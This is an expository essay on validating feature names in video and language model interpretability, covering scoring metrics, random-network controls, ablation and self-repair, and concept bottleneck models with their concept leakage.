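Suppose a researcher has named a feature "hand" at layer 8 of a video transformer and finds a similar one at layer 12. The later feature may be a copy, or it may be something computed from the earlier one, such as "hand gripping a cup". It may also respond to every hand except those holding cups, because another feature has absorbed them. The clips that activate the later feature most strongly can be much the same in all three cases, so they may not show which one is true. Similar directions aren't enough to tell either, since concept activation vectors (CAVs) for the same concept can have different effects in neighbouring layers.

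The researcher should therefore compare the "hand" feature at layer 8 and the later feature at layer 12 on the same clips, including cases where a narrower feature might activate instead, such as gloved hands and hands holding cups. If the later feature doesn't activate on some of these, the researcher can use a probe to check whether layer 12 still encodes the hand. If it does, the name is a poor description of the dictionary's feature but may still be right for the layer. To test whether the later feature depends on the earlier one, the researcher can switch off "hand" at layer 8 and compare the effect at layer 12 with the effect of switching off other features that are equally active in the same tokens.

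## Checking whether a name is right

A researcher needs to know whether the name "hand" is right at layer 8 before reusing it at layer 12. Each of the six checks below detects a different mistake. The early ones use only recorded activations and labelled clips, so it makes sense to run them before any intervention.

### Scoring a name on fresh clips

A name can be too broad or too narrow. To check for both errors, researchers need a random sample of clips that were not used to choose the name. If a feature fires on 200 of 10,000 such clips, precision is the share of those 200 that fit the name. Recall is the share of all clips fitting the name that make the feature fire. IoU falls when the name is too broad or too narrow.

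| Name | True of | Feature also fires on | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 3,000 clips | 190 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Hand pushing | 250 clips | 150 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hand pushing a cup | 40 clips | 40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

For "hand", the IoU is 190/(200 + 3,000 − 190). The name fits nearly every clip on which the feature fires, but the feature stays off in 2,810 other clips that show a hand. "Hand pushing" predicts much more accurately when the feature fires.

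Someone who looks only at the strongest examples will choose "hand", which is the worse name. If the nine strongest clips are typical of the 200, eight or nine of them show a hand and about seven show a hand pushing. Looking at more active clips doesn't help, because the evidence against "hand" is in the clips where the feature is off. Broadening a name never lowers its precision, so "something visible" would have a precision of 1.

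Saying that a feature "fires" also ignores how strongly it activates. If the feature reaches 20 when a hand pushes and 2 when a hand rests on a table, the name with the higher score may be "hand" at a threshold of 1 and "hand pushing" at a threshold of 10. Researchers should therefore report the scores at several thresholds, or use a score calculated directly from the activation values.

To describe each feature in the V-JEPA 2 study, Tjitrahardja chose five clips in which the feature peaked within two time steps of the moment when an object began to change. Many clips of such moments will show a hand doing something to an object, whichever feature is being studied. A fairer test of the description "hand adjusting an object" would include clips of other hand movements and count how often the feature stays off during them.

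### Checking the metric

A score is useful only if it falls when the name gets worse, and many popular scores don't. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, June 2025) puts most existing evaluations into one framework. Each evaluation compares two lists made from the same inputs, one recording the unit's activation and the other recording whether the concept is present. The evaluations differ in the metric, the source of the concept labels, the choice of inputs, and whether each entry stands for a whole input or a part of it, such as a pixel.

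The researchers then ran two sanity checks on 18 metrics. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the concept's positive labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds false positive labels at random until the concept has twice as many positive labels, which imitates a name that is too broad. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

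The table gives results for real units in vision and language models, using the definitions of "precision" and "recall" given above. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the name as a prediction of when the unit fires.

| Metric | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
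| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Precision alone | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Recall alone | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 88% | 60% | Fail |

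F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises the trade-off between them across thresholds. AUC measures how well the concept labels separate active from inactive inputs, while inverse AUC measures how well the unit's activation separates inputs with the concept from those without it.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on ten of 10,000 inputs, a rate common among SAE features, and its name fits exactly those ten. If we falsely apply the name to ten other inputs, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because the ten errors are among 9,990 inactive inputs.

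These results cast doubt on two common tests. Asking people whether a name fits the images that activate a unit most measures only precision, so it can't expose a name that is too broad. The CoSy benchmark, on which LINE did so well, uses inverse AUC on generated pictures, which favours narrow names such as "hen" over broader ones such as "bird". Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that any evaluation based on generated pictures will have this bias, because the prompts never label every input that contains the concept.

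In a second comparison, they used units whose concepts were already known, such as a classifier's output units, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct names above wrong ones. Correlation scored 0.88 out of 1, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, IoU 0.81 and precision alone 0.67. Cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation, so correlation is the safest default. In the hand example, if we treat the feature as either on or off, correlation is 0.20 for "hand", 0.66 for "hand pushing" and 0.44 for "hand pushing a cup".

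Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, because their false labels are random, whereas real naming errors follow a pattern. Still, replacing the random labels with real broader categories gave essentially the same results. No metric can correct for wrong concept labels. Scores that don't involve names also need checking, since most of the gap between the monosemanticity scores for VideoMAE and DINOv2 disappeared when CLIP was used.

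### Controls with nothing to find

A method might produce convincing names for any network, trained or not. Running it on an untrained network tests for this.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights in each matrix had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For 100 features per SAE, a language model described each feature from text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages activated the feature.

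In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored noticeably lower. In a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The method therefore needs some regularity in the input, but not a trained network.

The features themselves were different, and those from random networks mostly fired on one word or a few, such as "papers" or "small". Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each feature's activation across words, which is low when a single word accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose with depth in trained networks, as features came to cover more varied text, but stayed low in random ones. A random matrix *W* can preserve the sparse structure of its input, because if the input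 is a sparse mixture *Dz*, then *WDz* is also a sparse mixture with the same coefficients *z*.

One reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring method. This is reasonable, since a feature that fires on one word is very easy to describe and predict. But a high average score still doesn't show that a feature reflects anything learned. Heap and colleagues claim only this, and explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

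In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network but kept part of the SAE random. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or required each decoder column to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The table shows results for one layer of Gemma 2. The editing score measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others, such as its language, unchanged.

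| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy with one feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of features from the SAE with the nearly random decoder predicted activations with 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for the fully trained SAE. But this is balanced accuracy, since half of the test passages activated the feature, and a name that is too broad can still score well on it.

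Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but the baseline that keeps each column close to its random start still leaves plenty of room for learning. A column with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAEs with a fixed encoder or decoder are stricter controls, and they did clearly worse at editing here. Across the layers and models tested, the fully trained SAEs had significantly better editing scores in 20 of 30 comparisons. The experiment does show that a high score means little without a partly random dictionary's score on the same test.

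A small test on CLIP was also inconclusive. Korznikov and colleagues compared images that activated features of trained and random SAEs at four layers. Some trained features were clearer at layers 3 and 9, but many at layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous.

Some methods do pass the control by separating trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that looks for features in the raw dimensions of language models, without an SAE. The scores were 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for a random one, 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral. Of the 175 features sought in each random model, none reached the required 0.75 in Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did in Mistral. The paper's control used a single random seed.

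The equivalent test for video would be to replace V-JEPA 2's weights with random ones, train a new SAE on the resulting activations and name its features in the same way. The random network would probably still preserve brightness and position, so some features might get accurate names such as "bright patch at the lower left". Those names would not describe anything the network had learned, even though they fit the features. If 40 of 100 names pass in the trained network and 35 of 100 pass in the random one, the pass rate is weak evidence of what the network learned from training.

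### Repeating the test on another dataset

A name can also describe the dataset more than the feature. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated the unit asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they showed characters pulling things out of bags and pockets.

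Unit 221 was typical. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or strongly activating. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for single units, 82 per cent of the sets for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The units were token coordinates, so it isn't surprising that they were no easier to interpret than random directions.

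Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the layer. Each dataset occupies its own region, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and share a theme, but that theme changes from one dataset to the next. For example, a video unit that measures brightness might respond most to white plates in kitchen clips and to snow in skiing clips, so the wrong name, "plates" or "snow", would look convincing to anyone who checked only one of the datasets.

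Mixing datasets reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes the examples that activate each unit most strongly from the Pile, a collection of many text sources, and reports that each unit's examples came from at least two of those sources. But it leaves out activations below each unit's top range, so a name could still be wrong for those.

Tjitrahardja's features need this check because all the clips came from first-person video, and the 2,000 used for validation came from only 60 recordings. A researcher could test feature 3610, tentatively named "hand adjusting an object", on Something-Something V2 and on clips filmed from across a room. If the name is right, the feature should still fire on hands adjusting objects, and its activation should peak at the hands even when they are away from the centre of the frame. The researcher should set the name and threshold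 before testing, since choosing them again for each dataset would hide a failure.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

A name that fits the inputs on every dataset may still describe something the network doesn't use. The next check is to change the feature and observe the output. The researcher should write down the expected result first, because almost any change in the output looks meaningful afterwards.

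Suppose an action classifier is trained on V-JEPA 2, and one feature is named "hand pushing". If the network uses the feature as its name suggests, removing it should lower the scores for pushing actions and barely change the score for pouring. Adding the feature's direction to the network's activations for clips of a hand resting beside a cup should raise the scores for pushing. If removing the feature lowers every score equally, the feature matters, but the result doesn't support its name.

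Running the same test on random features shows how large an effect to expect by chance. These features should fire about as often and as strongly as the named feature, since removing a strong feature does more damage whatever it represents. If "hand pushing" affects the pushing scores more than any of 100 matched features does, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 100. However, a comparison with random features alone doesn't test a name. Dokme and Vishwanath included this comparison when they ablated ten features, but they were testing which features a probe relied on, not whether the features' names predicted the effect.

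Successful edits also need to be compared with a control, as the results for partly random SAEs show. The editing test used there learns which feature values to swap, so it can succeed by combining many imprecise directions. Changing a single feature chosen in advance by its name is a stricter test, because it involves no fitting.

### When another part of the network compensates

A failed prediction is harder to interpret because removing a feature may have little effect even if the network normally uses it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the predicted word's score, and its total effect, which is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output.

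For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct contribution, although we might expect it to be at least as large because damage to one layer should also disrupt later ones. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed much more than before. Suppose a layer normally adds 5 to a score and a later one adds 1, but the later one adds 4 once the first is gone. The score falls by only 2, so ablation understates the first layer's direct contribution by three fifths. Training that randomly switches off parts of a network might encourage later layers to compensate in this way, but this model wasn't trained like that.

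*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that other components usually compensate only partly for an ablated one, though they sometimes compensate fully or even too much. A few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation will generally still find them, but it is less reliable for borderline cases.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for backup components by removing the main circuit for a task and then testing the components that remain. This exposes backups that looked unimportant in the intact network. A researcher could remove the "hand pushing" feature, look for other features whose removal now lowers the pushing scores, and then remove them all together. The researcher would compare the effect with that of removing equally large groups of random features.

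Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these backups don't switch on in response to damage. Their experiments used language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, they changed the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict by a graded amount *λ*. At *λ* = 1 the neurons keep their normal values, at 0 they no longer distinguish true from false, and at −1 they take the values for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component *r* to the correct verdict then followed a straight line:

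$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

A component with own = 1 and *γ* = −3 contributes −2 in the intact network, 1 at *λ* = 0 and 4 at *λ* = −1. Its contribution rises from −2 to 1 because it opposes the main neurons, and its opposition weakens as their signal does. Someone who measured only those two values might think the component had begun to compensate for the weaker signal.

Across four models, 68 of 81 later components had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* also predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well. This is good evidence for one task, but it doesn't show that all compensation works this way. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output vocabulary concerned truth or falsity, and in a separate circuit in GPT-2, only seven of ten attention heads followed the law.

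Their method is useful even if the explanation turns out to be incomplete. Setting a feature to zero, or to its average, removes a different amount of signal from each input. Reducing the "hand pushing" feature in steps would show whether the scores for pushing fall steadily, and measuring other features at each step would show which ones offset the loss. Video transformers also hold redundant information, and erasing temporal features from them gave mixed results. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a name is wrong. There is good evidence for a name if ablating the feature has a specific effect that is larger than the effects of ablating random features.

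### Reporting how much of the layer the names cover

A few well-tested names can give the impression that someone has explained a whole layer. To prevent this, researchers should report how much of the layer's variance the dictionary reconstructs and what share of its features have names that passed. The variance explained is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

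where *x* is an activation vector, *x̂* its reconstruction and *x̄* the average over all inputs. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The share of variance a dictionary explains proves little about its features on its own. The forum post *stefanhex's shortform* reports that plain k-means clustering explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance in a set of activations, about as much as basic SAEs, though less than better ones. Variance is also an imperfect measure of importance, since later layers may depend on a small part of the signal. Researchers can check this by replacing the activations with their reconstructions and measuring the network's loss. If the loss rises by 0.2 with the reconstructions and by 2 with zeros in their place, the dictionary loses a tenth of what the layer contributes by this measure.

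Estimating the share of features that can be named requires a random sample. The 20 features that Tjitrahardja reviewed weren't chosen at random, so the proportion with descriptions can't be extended to the rest of the dictionary. Tjitrahardja's five tentative descriptions cover 0.03 per cent of the dictionary, and none has passed the checks above. An average clip activates 1,162 different features, so even if all five described features were active, they would make up less than half a per cent of the active features.

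If 40 of 100 randomly sampled features pass, the estimated share for the whole dictionary is roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Low figures are normal for single units. Bouanani and colleagues mention that only about 20 per cent of units were explainable by the criteria of FALCON, an earlier method for naming units in image networks.

Neither figure measures how much of the layer's activations the named features account for, because those features may be rare or weak. A researcher can measure this by reconstructing the activations from the named features alone. If the full dictionary explains 71 per cent of the layer's variance and the named features explain 10 per cent, features without a tested name account for another 61 per cent, and the dictionary leaves the remaining 29 per cent unexplained.

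## Networks built so that their internal states can be read

Naming the features of a trained network takes many checks and usually leaves most of a layer unnamed. Some researchers have instead designed video networks whose internal states are meant to be readable from the start. An early design, DeSTIN, describes each region of a video by comparing it with a list of learned patterns. Current designs score a set of named concepts and predict the action from those scores alone.

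### DeSTIN

In 2009, Arel, Rose and Coop introduced DeSTIN, a hierarchy of nodes that all work the same way, each covering a region of space and time. *A Novel Strategy for Hybridizing Subsymbolic and Symbolic Learning and Representation* (Goertzel, 2011) describes how information moves through it. The lowest nodes receive pixels. Each node clusters the sequences it receives and uses the centre of each cluster, its centroid, as a prototype. It outputs a list of probabilities, called its belief state, that shows how well the current input fits each learned pattern. Nodes in the next layer cluster the belief states of the nodes below them, and every node also receives the belief state of the node above it as context.

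For example, if each node has three centroids, a node might output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A parent with four children then receives 12 such numbers and learns its own centroids from them. The regions of the children together make up the parent's region, so a node that covers 16×16 pixels needs four children of 8×8. (Goertzel's own example has four children of 4×4, which would cover only a quarter of the region.)

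Goertzel groups DeSTIN with hierarchical temporal memory, a better-known design by Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, because both hierarchies divide space and time into nested regions. Goertzel expected DeSTIN to form internal categories for objects such as chairs and events such as falling without labels. DeSTIN's good results by 2012 were on small test problems.

### Connecting DeSTIN to a symbolic system

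DeSTIN's belief states are unlabelled, so *Perception Processing for General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2012) proposes a way to connect DeSTIN to OpenCog, a system that stores knowledge as a network of explicit symbols and reasons with them.

All nodes would share one list of centroids, and even a rotated or skewed input could match a centroid. In the original DeSTIN, centroid 5 might be an edge in one node and a nose in another. With 64 nodes and 20 centroids each, someone would have to interpret 1,280 patterns, compared with only 20 for a shared list.

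A search algorithm called Fishgram would then look through stored states for combinations that occur unusually often, such as centroid 6 directly above centroid 5. OpenCog could extend these patterns by reasoning, for instance, that a pattern found for centroid 5, a human nose, might also apply to centroid 617, a rabbit's nose, if people use the word "nose" for both. Finally, the patterns would go back into DeSTIN's nodes, which would compare new inputs with them as well as with the centroids.

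Goertzel illustrates the benefit with a simplified face that has a nose, a mouth below it, and either two adjacent eyes or sunglasses above it. We can write an input as four numbers for the presence of eyes, sunglasses, a nose and a mouth. A bare face is (1, 0, 1, 1) and a face with sunglasses is (0, 1, 1, 1). A single centroid for both would be their average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1).

| Input | Distance to the average | Distance to the nearer of two centroids | Fits the rule |
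|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face | 0.71 | 0 | Yes |
| Face with sunglasses | 0.71 | 0 | Yes |
| Nose and mouth only | 0.71 | 1 | No |

Two centroids can distinguish a face from a nose and mouth with nothing above them, which the average can't do, but the number of centroids needed grows quickly. If the distance between bare eyes can take five values and a mask can replace the mouth, there are (5 + 1) × 2 = 12 combinations, whereas the rule needs only one more "or".

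This weakness comes from using prototypes and doesn't apply to all networks. If *e*, *s*, *n* and *m* stand for the four numbers, a unit that computes ReLU(*e* + *s* + 2*n* + 2*m* − 4) outputs 1 for both faces and 0 for the nose and mouth alone. A modern network can therefore learn "eyes or sunglasses" without a symbolic system, though someone would still have to find the unit and name it.

Goertzel had implemented little of this when the papers appeared. By 2012, a Google Summer of Code project had begun work on making DeSTIN's states more regular and searching them with Fishgram. Neither paper tests the combined system, so they offer no evidence that its patterns would be easy to name. Goertzel expected that many nodes would not match any single English word, and left open whether human-like vision needs such rules.

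### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) starts from the names. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020. In its simplest form, it adds two linear steps to an encoder:

$$z=W_Cx,\qquad \hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(W_Az)$$

Here *x* is the encoder's output, *z* holds one score for each named concept, and *ŷ* gives the probability of each action. A concept's contribution to an action is its score multiplied by its weight in *W*_A. If "lifting" has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 2 for "bench press", it contributes 1.6.

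Each row of *W*_C is a linear probe. An ordinary probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, but the last step of a CBM computes its output from the concept scores alone.

*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents DANCE, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) for video with separate groups of concepts for motion, objects and scenes. To obtain the motion concepts, the researchers extracted people's joint positions from short segments of the training videos and clustered these pose sequences. Each cluster is a concept, which users see as a moving stick figure instead of a phrase. For the object and scene concepts, GPT-4o listed typical objects and places for each action, and a model that matches video with text estimated how well each one fitted a clip.

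Showing the motion seems to work better than describing it. Participants rated how well the concepts matched the clips that activated them on a five-point scale. Pose concepts averaged 4.3, compared with 3.4 for expert-defined concepts and 2.3 for GPT-4o's verbal descriptions.

*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoTIF, which also records when each concept occurs. It cuts a video into windows and measures how well each window matches phrases that a vision-language model proposed from training videos. An attention step lets a concept's score in one window draw on its scores in other windows, but not on other concepts' scores, so each contribution can be traced to one phrase. Keeping the concepts separate reduced accuracy on Something-Something V2 by up to 10.1 points compared with letting them mix.

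Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026), in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, feed similar scores into an ordinary transformer, which mixes the concepts freely. They estimate a concept's importance by setting its score to zero throughout the video and measuring the change in the prediction.

| Model | Dataset | With concepts | Without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANCE | KTH | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| DANCE | Penn Action | 98.1% | 97.8% |
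| DANCE | HAA-100 | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| DANCE | UCF-101 | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Yoshiyama and colleagues | YouCook2 | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Yoshiyama and colleagues | ActivityNet, household | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| MoTIF | HMDB51 | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| MoTIF | UCF-101 | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| MoTIF | Something-Something V2 | 40.4% | 76.8% |

For DANCE and for Yoshiyama and colleagues' model, both columns use the same encoder, so the differences are a fair measure of how much accuracy each model loses by using concepts. MoTIF is compared with VideoMAE V2, a different network, and part of the gap comes from MoTIF's frozen encoder. Adapting a smaller version of that encoder to Something-Something V2 raised MoTIF's accuracy from 37.3 to 44.8 per cent.

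Even so, a gap of 36 points on the dataset that depends most on movement suggests that lists of phrases capture motion poorly. MoTIF can use order, since shuffling artificial sequences whose class depended only on order cut its accuracy from 87.0 to 21.1 per cent, close to the chance level of about 20. But on Something-Something V2, shuffling the windows lowered accuracy by only about three points. DANCE's pose sequences might capture more movement, but Lee and colleagues didn't test DANCE on this dataset, where most clips show hands and objects rather than whole bodies.

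### Correcting a concept by hand

Users of a CBM can change a concept's score and see how the prediction changes. DANCE labelled one cricket clip as table tennis, mainly because of the scene concept "table tennis club". Switching that concept off corrected the prediction.

They also edited the weights of whole classes to improve DANCE's accuracy on videos with replaced backgrounds. For "volleyball spiking", a relevant motion concept was active but had a weight of zero. Setting it to 1 corrected 98 clips and caused one new error. With similar edits for golf and tennis swings, accuracy rose from 77.7 to 82.0 per cent. This is good evidence that readable weights help people find specific faults.

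Knab and colleagues first tested whether MoTIF's predictions depend on a few concepts. Setting the most influential concept to zero throughout a video left 50 per cent of predictions unchanged on Breakfast, a set of cooking videos, compared with 97 per cent for a random concept. They then tried to correct 30 errors from Breakfast and 30 from HMDB51 by changing up to four concepts by hand. This corrected 80 per cent of the errors on Breakfast and 83 per cent on HMDB51.

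The repair rates are less impressive than they look because the researchers chose errors in which the correct class was already among the top five. Someone who knows the correct class can also change the scores of the concepts with the largest weights for that class, whether or not those scores were wrong. A stricter test would have people correct the scores from the video without knowing the class, and would count both the errors they repair and the correct predictions they spoil.

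### Forecasting with named concepts

*Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to predicting what people will do next. Its model, TRACE, receives five windows of 32 frames and computes a value between 0 and 1 for each of 128 concepts. It then predicts the concept values for the next window, uses these to predict the values for the window after that, and so on. At each step, a linear classifier predicts the activity from the concept values. Editing one concept's value can therefore affect later predictions.

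The table shows accuracy three windows ahead. The black-box network uses the same video features without concepts.

| Forecast | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 67.4% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Variant that keeps the last observed concepts | 66.0% | 42.9% | 38.2% |
| Repeating the true current activity | 62.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| TRACE, only where the activity changes | 21.0% | 16.1% | 16.3% |
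| Black-box network, only where the activity changes | 30.7% | 18.2% | 19.3% |

Predicting how the concepts change adds little, since a variant that keeps the last observed values does almost as well. Repeating the current activity does much better than TRACE on two of the datasets, though this comparison is unfair because TRACE has to recognise the current activity itself. The black-box network does better where the activity changes, particularly on BARISTA.

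The links that TRACE learns between concepts are also weak explanations. Training with different random seeds produced largely different links, and reversing the five strongest links had almost no effect on the forecasts.

Whether edits help depends mostly on what the editor knows. The next table gives the share of wrong forecasts that became correct.

| Edits | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
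|---|---|---|---|
| Five concepts, using only the observed video | 2.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Current activity set to its true value | 3.3% | 35.3% | 23.3% |
| Five concepts, using the real next window and the true future activity | 20.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |

A person watching live video cannot see what happens next, so the first two rows are closer to practical use. Stating the current activity helps considerably on two of the datasets, but the problem of choosing useful concept edits from the observed video is still unsolved.

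### Concept leakage

The main objection to CBMs is that a score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose a CBM must distinguish pushing from pulling, and its only concept is "hand". Every clip shows a hand, so knowing that a hand is present does not help. But training could make the score 0.9 when the hand pushes and 0.7 when it pulls. Both scores correctly indicate a hand, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 separates the two actions perfectly.

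*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

where *y* is the action, *ĉ* is the score, *c* is the yes-or-no concept and *H* is the remaining uncertainty. If half the clips show pushing, knowing that there is a hand leaves one bit of uncertainty about the action. Knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

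Leakage makes the explanation misleading, because a user sees "hand" as the reason for "pulling". It also makes corrections unpredictable. If a user sets "hand" to 1 in a pulling clip because a hand is clearly visible, the prediction changes to pushing. Checking the concepts' accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that identifies men by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

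One remedy is to train the concepts separately from the task and round each score to 0 or 1 before the classifier receives it. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), leakage is then impossible by definition. In the example, both scores become 1 and the classifier has to guess. A rounded concept may still not match its name. MoTIF misclassified a clip of someone applying lipstick as shaving because its "barber chair" concept responded to a seated person, and the same error could occur with rounded scores.

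Rounding concepts to yes or no often lowers accuracy somewhat. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) compared CBMs with and without rounding on three sets of photographs, and rounding lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, and it was more accurate than the unrounded CBM on all three sets.

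Park's model also updates the other concepts when a user corrects one. Suppose it has two equally likely profiles, one in which a pan and a stove each have a 90 per cent chance of being present, and one in which each has a 10 per cent chance. The probability of a stove is initially 50 per cent. If the user confirms a pan, the first profile's probability rises to 90 per cent, and the probability of a stove rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent.

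Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is worth having because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for recognising reptiles lacks "scales", a model without leakage will make avoidable errors. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that a CBM without leakage still can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list. He proposes training the model to also predict well when a user has set every concept to its true value. Leaked information can then improve the model's unedited predictions without harming those it makes after a user corrects the concepts.

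This is a good defence of using leaky CBMs for prediction and correction. It doesn't help someone who wants to know what a layer represents, because even with a harmless leak, the concept score contains information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

### Leakage in the video models

DANCE trains its concept scores before its classifier, and MoTIF, TRACE and the model by Yoshiyama and colleagues all start with scores from a frozen encoder. The action labels can therefore influence the scores less than in a CBM trained all at once. But leakage can occur even without this influence, because unrounded concept scores preserve some of the structure of the original data, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains.

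With enough concepts, the concept scores can preserve all the information in the encoder's output. Suppose the output is the vector (3, 1), and the directions for "cup" and "hand" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The scores are then 3 and 2.6. The first score is the vector's first coordinate, and a classifier can recover the second as (2.6 − 0.6 × 3)/0.8 = 1, whatever the two concepts are called. The same holds for any list of concepts with at least as many linearly independent directions as the vector has entries.

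Yoshiyama and colleagues used lists of about 6,000 to 10,000 concepts, probably far more than the number of entries in their encoder's output. Their best models keep only the highest scores in each segment, which rules out this simple recovery, but they don't round those scores.

The choice of names also seems to matter little for accuracy. Yoshiyama and colleagues got nearly the same results with detailed sentences as with simple verb–object phrases once they kept at least ten concepts per segment. Replacing TRACE's specialised concept lists with a single general one changed its accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Perhaps all these lists cover the relevant content, or perhaps the scores mainly serve as a new set of coordinates for the encoder's output. Replacing the phrases' vectors with random ones would help to decide between these explanations. If accuracy stayed the same, that accuracy would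 not be evidence that the predictions depend on the named concepts.

Leakage is hard to measure directly without reliable concept labels, and these video models were designed not to need them. The closest thing to a test is a check by Knab and colleagues of whether TRACE's concept values match the concepts' names. They used Gemma, a vision-language model, to judge whether each concept was visible in the real frames. Measured against Gemma's judgments, the concept values had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Against 240 labels by one of the researchers, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77. Gemma scored only 0.69 against those same labels, so part of the poor match is Gemma's error. At best, a high value for "filled mug" in TRACE is moderate evidence that a filled mug is visible.

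### The encoder below the bottleneck

In a concept bottleneck model, only the values in one added layer have names, and the encoder beneath it remains unexplained. If DANCE were used with a 24-layer encoder, its concept scores would be a linear readout of the last layer, and the 24 layers would be as hard to interpret as before. A high score for "lifting" might come from upward movement, the positions of the arms at different times, or a barbell in the video.

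When Lee and colleagues reversed a clip of someone bowing, DANCE's prediction changed to "burpee", with a motion resembling standing up among the main reasons. This shows that the scores depend on frame order in at least one clip, but not how the encoder computes them. Finding that out would require the same tests of motion and appearance as for any other network.

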